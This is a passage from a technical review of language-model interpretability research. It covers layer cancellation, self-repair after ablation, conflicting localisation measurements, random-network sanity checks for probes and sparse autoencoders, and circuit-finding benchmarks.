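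A cosine of −0.2 between two layers' contributions still leaves most of the first in place. If one layer adds (1, 0) and the next adds (−0.2, 0.98), which has the same length, the second layer removes a fifth of what the first added, and most of its own contribution is in a new direction.

Patrawala and colleagues used two null models to judge whether such values could arise by chance. In the first, both contributions are random vectors with 4,096 entries, which puts −0.1 more than six standard deviations below zero. However, real contributions vary mainly along several hundred directions, which makes large cosines more likely. The second null model therefore pairs one layer's contribution at one token with the next layer's contribution at a different token. These cosines averaged −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, which puts −0.1 about three standard deviations below the average.

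In the second comparison, the contributions of adjacent layers oppose each other only at the same token. This also rules out the simple explanation that adjacent layers always add fixed vectors pointing in opposite directions, because those vectors would oppose each other at different tokens as well. The effect develops during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it after 5% of training, and it first appeared in a checkpoint at 21%.

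A correlation between two layers could still come from something earlier that affects both. Patrawala and colleagues tested this by rescaling the first layer's contribution, a, before the second layer received it. The input to the second layer became

earlier stream + (1 + α)a,

with α between −1 and 1. The second layer's opposition to a grew almost linearly with α, so it depends on what the first layer wrote. When they removed the contribution entirely (α = −1), the cosine often became positive, which means that the second layer supplied some of what was missing. Above about three times the normal contribution, the opposition weakened.

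They then used the Jacobian J of the second layer's contribution to find which parts of a that layer opposes, by computing the eigenvalues of (J + Jᵀ)/2. A negative eigenvalue means that the layer opposes a disturbance along that direction, and a positive one means that it reinforces the disturbance. Among the 50 directions along which a was strongest, the eigenvalues formed two clusters, one near −1 and one near 0.5. For pairs of layers that did not cancel, the eigenvalues clustered around zero. The cancellation is therefore selective, but these 50 directions accounted for only a little over 15% of a, so the rest may behave differently.

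Patrawala and colleagues interpret an eigenvalue of −1 as complete removal of a disturbance, but this holds only along the original direction. If a layer responds to a disturbance of (1, 0) by adding (−1, 1), the result is (0, 1), which has no component along the original direction but is just as long. This could realistically happen, because Fernando and Guitchounts found that the layers' own computations are strongly non-normal.

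One proposed cause is normalisation, which removes information about the residual stream's length from each sublayer's input. A sublayer might therefore add too much, and the next might correct the excess. Patrawala and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because the effect persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalise each sublayer's output. They suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million".

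They did not test this hypothesis directly but offer evidence that cancellation depends on context. Llama showed more cancellation later in a text, and more on numbers, dates and punctuation than on ordinary words. The evidence on dates is thin because "Jul" and "Today" each occurred exactly 100 times in 100 responses, with no variation in the number of cancellations, so both probably came from the same header each time.

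A layer's activation includes what that layer has just added, and the next layer may remove some of it. A probe or sparse autoencoder trained at one layer alone therefore can't show whether a feature will persist or is about to disappear. This risk applies mainly to the layer's latest contribution, because the next layer does not systematically oppose earlier ones. Reading the same direction one or two layers later is a simple check.

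### Correction or dilution?

A disturbance can also seem to fade because the stream grows. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes growing activations as a well-known property of models that normalise the input to each sublayer. If a disturbance keeps its length while the stream becomes ten times as long, its size relative to the stream falls to a tenth of what it was, although no layer has corrected it.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue that Llama 3.1 8B actively weakens injected vectors. They added a concept vector to the activations at an early layer. At each later layer, they compared the activations with those from a normal run, measuring the cosine similarity between the two, the ratio of their lengths, and the projection of their difference onto the injected vector. Over these layers, the cosine similarity moved back towards 1 and the projection decayed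 roughly exponentially.

The table uses invented numbers to show what these measurements can distinguish. A disturbance of length 1 starts at right angles to a stream of length 10, and the stream then grows to a length of 100.

| Outcome | Cosine | Projection onto the injected vector | Length of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.995 | 1 | 1 |
| Only diluted | 1.000 | 1 | 1 |
| Turned in another direction | 1.000 | 0 | 1 |
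| Corrected | 1.000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Turned and amplified | 0.995 | 0.1 | 10 |

The cosine recovers even when the layers do nothing about the disturbance, so its recovery is not evidence of correction. The falling projection is better evidence. Layers only add to the stream, so the difference between the runs at a later layer is the injected vector plus all the changes in what the layers have added since the injection. Dilution alone would leave the projection at its original value. For the projection to fall, later layers must have changed what they add in a way that counteracts the injected vector.

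That still doesn't show that the whole disturbance shrank, because it may have moved to other directions. The length of the full difference would show whether it did, but Hahami and colleagues don't report that length. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude*, the full difference grew many times over, though for a different model and different disturbances. Repeating the measurement with a random vector of equal length would show whether the response is specific to concepts or occurs with any added vector.

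Guda's experiments show a more striking recovery, with the same ambiguity. At an early layer, rotating the few directions along which prompts differ most turned that part of the activation by about 102°. By the second-to-last layer, the angle had fallen to 0.2–1.7° in all seven models without separate expert networks and to 1.8–4.7° in the three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward networks. On more varied prompts, up to 30° remained in one of the mixture-of-experts models.

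Angles can also recover through dilution. Suppose the original component is (1, 0) and the rotated one is (0, 1), an angle of 90°. If later layers add (50, 0) to both, the results are (51, 0) and (50, 1), which are only about 1° apart even though the difference between them is as long as before.

Normalisation makes later layers respond less to a diluted disturbance, but the matrices that follow can amplify it again. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) leaves open which effect is larger in trained models. Existing measurements support the view that layers actively oppose a disturbance along its original direction, and that it is also diluted to some extent. They don't establish that layers generally return a disturbed activation to its normal course.

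### When a model reports the disturbance

Hahami and colleagues also asked the model whether it had detected an injected vector. With the strongest injection at layer 0, the model appeared to detect the vector 97.3% of the time, after they adjusted for its usual preference for "no". They then repeated the injections with questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

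The apparent self-report was a general shift towards "yes". The logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" rose by 3.19 on the question about the injection and by 3.22 on the unrelated questions. The two changes correlated at 0.999 across all 40 combinations of layer and strength.

Such a shift can't explain why the model could locate an injection. When Hahami and colleagues disturbed one of ten sentences, the model picked the right one up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also identified the stronger of two injections up to 83% of the time. Both abilities were limited to injections in early layers and disappeared by about layer 11.

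Hahami and colleagues attribute this limit to recovery and to the number of layers left. After an injection at layer 2, the logit lens identified the correct sentence among five 28% of the time at layer 4 and 72% of the time by layer 20, so the model does seem to need many layers to produce the answer. Dilution may contribute but is unlikely to be the main reason, because injection strengths four times as high as the best early setting did not restore the ability at layers 11 to 20.

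### Self-repair after ablation

Removing a component disturbs a model much more than slightly changing its activations, but performance often drops less than expected. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that later attention layers partly made up for a removed one, and called this the Hydra effect. A year later, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that models also tolerate having whole layers deleted or swapped. The residual stream explains part of that tolerance. Deleting a layer removes its contribution but leaves the earlier ones in place, so the next layer still receives an input close to its usual one.

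Rushing and Nanda concluded in 2024 that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. They traced some of it to the final normalisation. Removing a component can reduce the norm of the residual stream, and because the normalisation divides by that norm, it then scales up the remaining components' outputs. They also found neurons in late layers that counteract an earlier attention head's output, and do so less when the head is removed.

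*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this relaxation is the general explanation. Suppose one component adds 3 to the correct answer's logit and a later one always subtracts 40% of whatever the first adds, here 1.2, leaving a net gain of 1.8. Deleting the first component removes 3, but the output falls by only 1.8 because the later component no longer subtracts 1.2. The model seems to have repaired 1.2 of the damage, although the later component followed the same rule throughout.

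A deletion can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on in an emergency, because it tests only one point. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually. Four models had to judge statements true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal for the verdict. They set these neurons to values between their activation on a true statement and on its false counterpart, and measured the contribution of later components at each value. If λ is 1 in the ordinary run, 0 at the midpoint and −1 after a full swap, their formula for a component's contribution is

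contribution = baseline + γλ.

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, meaning that its support for the verdict grows as the signal weakens. Support from a backup that switches on would instead stay flat at first and then rise.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two values in between with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. This suggests that the components respond gradually rather than switching suddenly, but Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well. The response levelled off beyond a full swap. They selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may differ in the rest of the model.

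Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the repair comes from each source. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John and removed attention heads that copy the correct name. Their accounting is

loss at the output = direct contribution removed − release − backup − normalisation.

Release is the drop in suppression by heads that normally lower the logit of the predicted name, such as the copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2. Backup is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and feed-forward sublayers. In GPT-2 XL, removing the top ten copying heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from release, 0.51 from backup and the rest from normalisation. A counterweight would produce release. The backup term could include counterweights too, but Gupta and colleagues did not vary the signal gradually, so we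 can't tell from their measurements whether it does.

The balance changed with model size. Gupta and colleagues estimated what happens in each of six Pythia models after an ablation that removes 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The table gives approximate values for the smallest and largest models.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Release of suppression | 0.37 | 0.05 |
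| Backup and normalisation | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Loss at the output | −0.05 | 0.38 |

The small model ended up slightly better than before, while about three quarters of the large one's loss remained. One reason is that the large model had less suppression to release. In ordinary runs, the suppressing heads lowered the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits in the small model and 0.2 in the large one. A model that forms its answer without an excess to correct later is also less able to compensate when a component fails.

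Milder damage was also partly repaired. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten copying heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. When they compressed or pruned heads across the Pythia models, repair was again weaker in larger models. These results all come from a single, simple task, so larger models may still be more robust on other tasks.

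## Where the measurements disagree, and how they are themselves tested

Typos are a naturally occurring disturbance, and a model that solves a maths problem may fail on the same problem with a few typos. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers responsible in three ways and got three different answers. They identified the layers where activations differ most between the clean and mistyped text, the layers where inserting the clean activation restores the right answer, and the layers where a small trained addition to the model repairs the damage.

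### Three measurements of one failure

Labiosa and colleagues corrupted problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that the models solve step by step in writing. The six types of corruption included typos, scanning errors and words replaced by homophones.

Their first measurement is layer-wise representation divergence:

LRD(l) = 1 − cos(h_clean(l), h_noisy(l)).

Each h is the activation after layer l, averaged over all tokens of the text. Averaging makes the comparison possible even when a typo changes the number of tokens. The divergence is 0 if the two averages point in the same direction.

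The second measurement is activation patching. The researchers collected problems that a model solved in the clean version but failed in the noisy one. They then replaced one layer's activation in the noisy run with the activation from the clean run, and counted how often the model solved the problem. To check the procedure, they patched all layers at once, which should restore nearly every correct answer. They treated a model's patching results as reliable only if this restored at least 80% of the correct answers.

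The third measurement used a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights, in the attention sublayers of about five adjacent layers. The adapter was trained on noisy problems with correct solutions while the rest of the model stayed fixed. The score is the change in accuracy on noisy problems.

The divergence followed two patterns. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, it was large in the first layers and had fallen by 21% to 60% by the last layer. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it started small and grew with depth. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the growth was stronger in larger models. The average divergence in the deepest third of the layers was 1.59 times that in the shallowest third at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.90 times at 7 billion and 4.10 times at 14 billion.

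The first pattern looks like error correction, but dilution could also produce it. A larger divergence also doesn't mean that the model fails more often. On three other kinds of typo, the divergence at the last layer was over four times as large in Llama-3 as in Phi-3.5, but Llama-3 kept 87% to 90% of the answers it had previously got right, while Phi-3.5 kept only 60% to 72%.

Patching worked best in early layers, roughly layers 1 to 8 in both Phi-3.5 and Llama-3. The table gives rank correlations, which compare only how two measurements order the layers.

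| Model | Answers restored by patching all layers | Divergence and patching | Patching and adapter repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% | −0.88 | +0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | −0.72 | −0.64 |
| Mistral-7B | at most 65% | −0.75 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | +0.03 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | +0.39 | +0.74 |

Only the first two models passed the patching check. In both, restoring the clean activation helped least in the layers where the clean and noisy activations differed most.

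These correlations rest on little independent data, because adjacent layers behave alike. Labiosa and colleagues estimate that each model's layers amount to only three to five independent observations. Four independent points fall in perfectly rising or falling order by chance one time in twelve, so the reported p-values below 0.001 are hard to trust.

For Llama-3, the method itself would also be expected to produce a negative correlation. While the model writes its solution, each new token attends to the prompt at every layer. If the patch covers the whole prompt, patching layer 1 removes the noise from the prompt representations that nearly all layers attend to, while patching layer 25 leaves most of them noisy. Patching would then have a larger effect at early layers, whatever those layers compute. Because divergence grows with depth in this model, the two measurements would correlate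 negatively.

The −0.88 correlation for Phi-3.5 is more puzzling. Divergence and the benefit of patching are both high in the model's early layers, which suggests a positive correlation. The correlation could still be negative if divergence drops right after the first layer or two and then slowly rises, because a rank correlation gives little weight to a brief spike.

### Adapters that make things worse

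The adapters rarely helped. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy on noisy problems. The third window is layers 8 to 11 for Qwen, and "deepest" means the last four or five layers.

| Layers adapted | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 | −5.3 | −7.8 | – |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
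| Deepest | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Labiosa and colleagues leave out the other two models because Mistral's adapters were trained with a badly chosen learning rate and Gemma's had almost no effect. Their results only partly support their conclusion that the layers flagged by the diagnostics are the worst places for an adapter. In Phi-3.5, patching points to layers 1 to 8, but adapters there lowered performance by only about a point, and the worst window was just after them. In Llama-3, an adapter at layers 5 to 9 did lower performance by 6.4 points, but when they later trained new adapters, the one at layers 10 to 14 lowered it by 12.2. Qwen2.5-7B failed the patching check, and its worst window was the one they had predicted in advance would be best, based on statistics of the model's weights and gradients. So none of these diagnostics found a good place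 for an adapter, and the deepest layers were the least harmful.

They propose cascade disruption as the cause. A patch inserts the right activation for one prompt, whereas an adapter applies one learned correction to every prompt, including clean ones, and any change it makes at an early layer alters the input to all later layers. To test this, they compared the activations of the adapted and original models on clean problems. The activations were identical before the adapted window and differed at every layer after it. The total difference across layers was largest for the earliest windows. Windows with a larger total also tended to have lower accuracy on noisy problems, with correlations between −0.43 and −0.66 in four models.

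With six windows per model, none of these correlations is significant, and the sum is larger for early windows because more layers follow them. The adapters at layers 0 to 4 did much less harm than those a little deeper, whereas they should have done the most if disruption of later layers were the main cause. Something about the middle layers therefore seems to matter as well.

The adapters that covered all layers lowered accuracy on clean problems by 8 to 14 points, about as much as on noisy ones, so they seem to have made the models worse at the maths itself. Training the same adapters on clean problems would show how much of the harm comes from the training and how much from the attempt to correct typos. On multiple-choice questions, where the model writes very little, accuracy changed by no more than half a point in all but one case. That fits the suggestion that the damage accumulates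 as a model writes a long solution.

An earlier version of the experiment stopped each answer after 100 tokens and counted unfinished answers as empty. Under this limit, an adapter at layers 15 to 19 of Phi-3.5, trained with an extra penalty for changing the model's activations, appeared to raise accuracy by 7.3 points. When Labiosa and colleagues increased the limit to 512 tokens, the same adapter lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

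A tight limit on answer length raises the scores of models that write short answers. Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems but half of its solutions exceed the limit, so it scores 40%. An adapter then lowers the true solve rate to 70% but shortens the answers, so that only a tenth of the solutions exceed the limit and the score rises to 63%. The score has risen by 23 points even though the true solve rate has fallen by 10. The same error could affect any steering or ablation experiment that scores written reasoning, so a comparison matched for answer length is recommended.

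### Locating a fact and editing it

Research on stored facts had already found that the layers where an intervention restores an answer can differ from those where a lasting change works best. In causal tracing, researchers add noise to the words that name a subject, such as "The Space Needle", until the model no longer completes "is in the city of" with "Seattle". They then restore the clean activations at a few layers and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. Developers of editing methods had used the results to choose which layer's weights to edit to change a model's answer.

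Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this choice is justified for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completed correctly, and traced each one. They then used an editing method called ROME, which changes one feed-forward matrix, to insert a false answer at each of several layers. Their main score is

(new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability),

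where both terms refer to the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit made the false answer certain.

At layer 6, ROME's default, edits tended to work slightly less well for facts with stronger tracing effects at that layer (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. Across all edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

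These percentages are less dramatic than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variance therefore probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to explain. Stronger evidence comes from further experiments in which Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. There, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of the largest additions came from a task that copied the tracing set-up, where the edit made the model give the true answer to a noisy input.

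They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what many other layers contribute, because information about a fact accumulates in the residual stream. If so, the layer where tracing finds the fact in the model's activations need not be the layer where changing the weights has the most effect. Tracing can still help editors choose which token to target. It had already pointed to the last token of the subject's name, and edits aimed at that token work better on average than edits aimed at others. The experiments covered short factual prompts in English and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

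The adapter experiments extend this result from stored facts to typos, and from single-matrix edits to trained corrections. Labiosa and colleagues' explanation for adapters also fits weight edits. Patching restores the right activation for one run, but an edited matrix has to work for every prompt.

### Pointing the instruments at untrained networks

A layer sweep always has a highest-scoring layer, and a search for features always produces some. One way to test such results is to apply the same method to a network with random weights.

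*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found regions whose activity seemed to predict the people's emotions. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that interpretability has a similar problem and proposes a check that works with any method that yields a score. Researchers apply the method to the trained model and to B copies with random weights, then compute

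p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 0.048, so even a few copies can support a conclusion at the usual 5% threshold.

The paper applied this check to probes, using 100 random copies each time. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than probes on the random copies. The words of a review already reveal much of its sentiment, and a probe can still read them after they pass through random layers. Shuffling the labels, the usual control, would have missed this. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers passed the check.

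A third test used probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M. The random copies kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers. Probes had an R² of about 0.45 on the embeddings alone and about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model scored clearly higher by its final layers, so training added something to what the embeddings contain. In each case, only the score above the random copies is evidence about what the layers have learned. As with Hewitt and Liang's untrained network, the information may still be present in the other layers.

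Sparse autoencoders, which earlier experiments used to steer models between context and memory, have been tested in a similar way. Researchers often judge an autoencoder by whether its features are easy to describe. One language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description, and a second uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. Features from the trained and random versions got similar scores in the largest model, but the gap was wider in the smallest models.

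The features in the random networks were often real but trivial. A random layer still turns the same word into a similar activation each time, so a feature can respond to a single word, which makes it very easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding, the scores fell close to chance.

A different statistic, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, did separate the trained networks from the random ones. The spread stayed low in random models but increased with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later layers contain more abstract features. The paper therefore doesn't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models, only that a high average score for descriptions doesn't show that the features came from training.

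In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction. On Gemma-2-2B, this version scored 0.88 for ease of description, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained autoencoder. It did at least as well as the normal one at changing one fact about a city while leaving others alone.

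However, training can change a direction substantially while leaving it "close to random". A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 at right angles to it, and training determines where that component points, with many possibilities in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Versions with completely fixed random parts did worse, explaining about 60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for normal training, and scoring about 0.6 instead of 0.73 on the editing test. Even so, these random directions scored high enough that an editing score alone is weak evidence of whether a feature belongs to the model.

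In the same paper, Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the designs found only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of which were the most common ones, and the fourth found 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features.

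### Scoring methods on shared tasks

A method that passes these checks may still be worse than its rivals. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark that compares localisation methods on the same models, prompts and hidden test sets. One track concerns circuits, which are small sets of connections between attention heads and feed-forward sublayers that supposedly perform a task. To score a circuit, the benchmark replaces everything outside it with activations from a contrasting prompt and computes

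faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty).

Each term is a logit difference, the correct answer's logit minus the logit of the answer to the contrasting prompt. In the "empty" model, every component has been replaced. If the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 in the empty model and 3 in a circuit with 5% of the connections, that circuit's faithfulness is 0.75.

Each method must supply circuits of many sizes, so researchers can't report only the size that scores best. The benchmark reports two numbers. The first is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, where lower is better. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they contain more than half of the connections scores about 0.75, and random circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75. The second is the average faithfulness, where higher is better. It can exceed 1 because a circuit without the components that suppress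 the correct answer, such as GPT-2's copy-suppressing heads, is biased more strongly toward that answer than the full model is.

A form of attribution patching was the best overall of the first methods tested. It estimates the effect of each connection from gradients instead of patching connections one by one, and its average distance was between 0.00 and 0.22 across models and tasks. Exact patching is far slower and was no more reliable. On the sentences about Mary and John, its distance was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5-0.5B. It also identified the true connections less well than random scores did in a small model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known circuit. They had to run exact patching on fewer examples. The method also tests each connection alone, so it can miss effects that appear only when several connections change together.

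*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark. One team averaged the scores of four methods, which raised average faithfulness on GPT-2 small to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the best attribution method. Another team discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. Its average distance was at most 0.08 on most tasks, but 0.45 for Llama 3.1 8B on simple multiple-choice questions, where plain attribution patching had scored 0.09. Several methods already scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on the sentences about Mary and John, so that task can hardly distinguish them any more. The best score on the harder science questions was still 0.18.

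The second track tests whether a method can find a named variable inside an activation. One hypothesis is that a model answering a multiple-choice question first works out the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter. The score is interchange accuracy, a measure from causal abstraction. The table gives averages over layers for Gemma-2-2B on easy science questions.

| How the method describes the activation | Position of the answer | Letter of the answer |
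|---|---|---|
| Directions trained with DAS | 76% | 88% |
| Selected single entries | 63% | 82% |
| Selected principal components | 64% | 78% |
| Selected autoencoder features | 54% | 70% |

Autoencoder features did no better than the activation's own entries, even though nobody expects a single entry to have a meaning. Mueller and colleagues take this and the strong result for DAS as signs that the benchmark can detect progress. But DAS trains its directions to raise the same score on other examples, so Tanyel and Ayvaz's warning about excess effects applies to it too. According to Arad and colleagues, the one team that entered this track of the competition made significant gains with nonlinear maps, which can do part of the computation themselves.

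More than one explanation can also score well. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The circuit that contains only A reproduces the network's output perfectly when B is set to 0, and so does the circuit that contains only B when A is set to 0. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest one doesn't decide between them. If the input is 0 and A is set to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Doing the same with B rules out the circuit with only A, so both places belong in the explanation. In a large network with many redundant routes, researchers don't know in advance which interventions would separate the candidate explanations.
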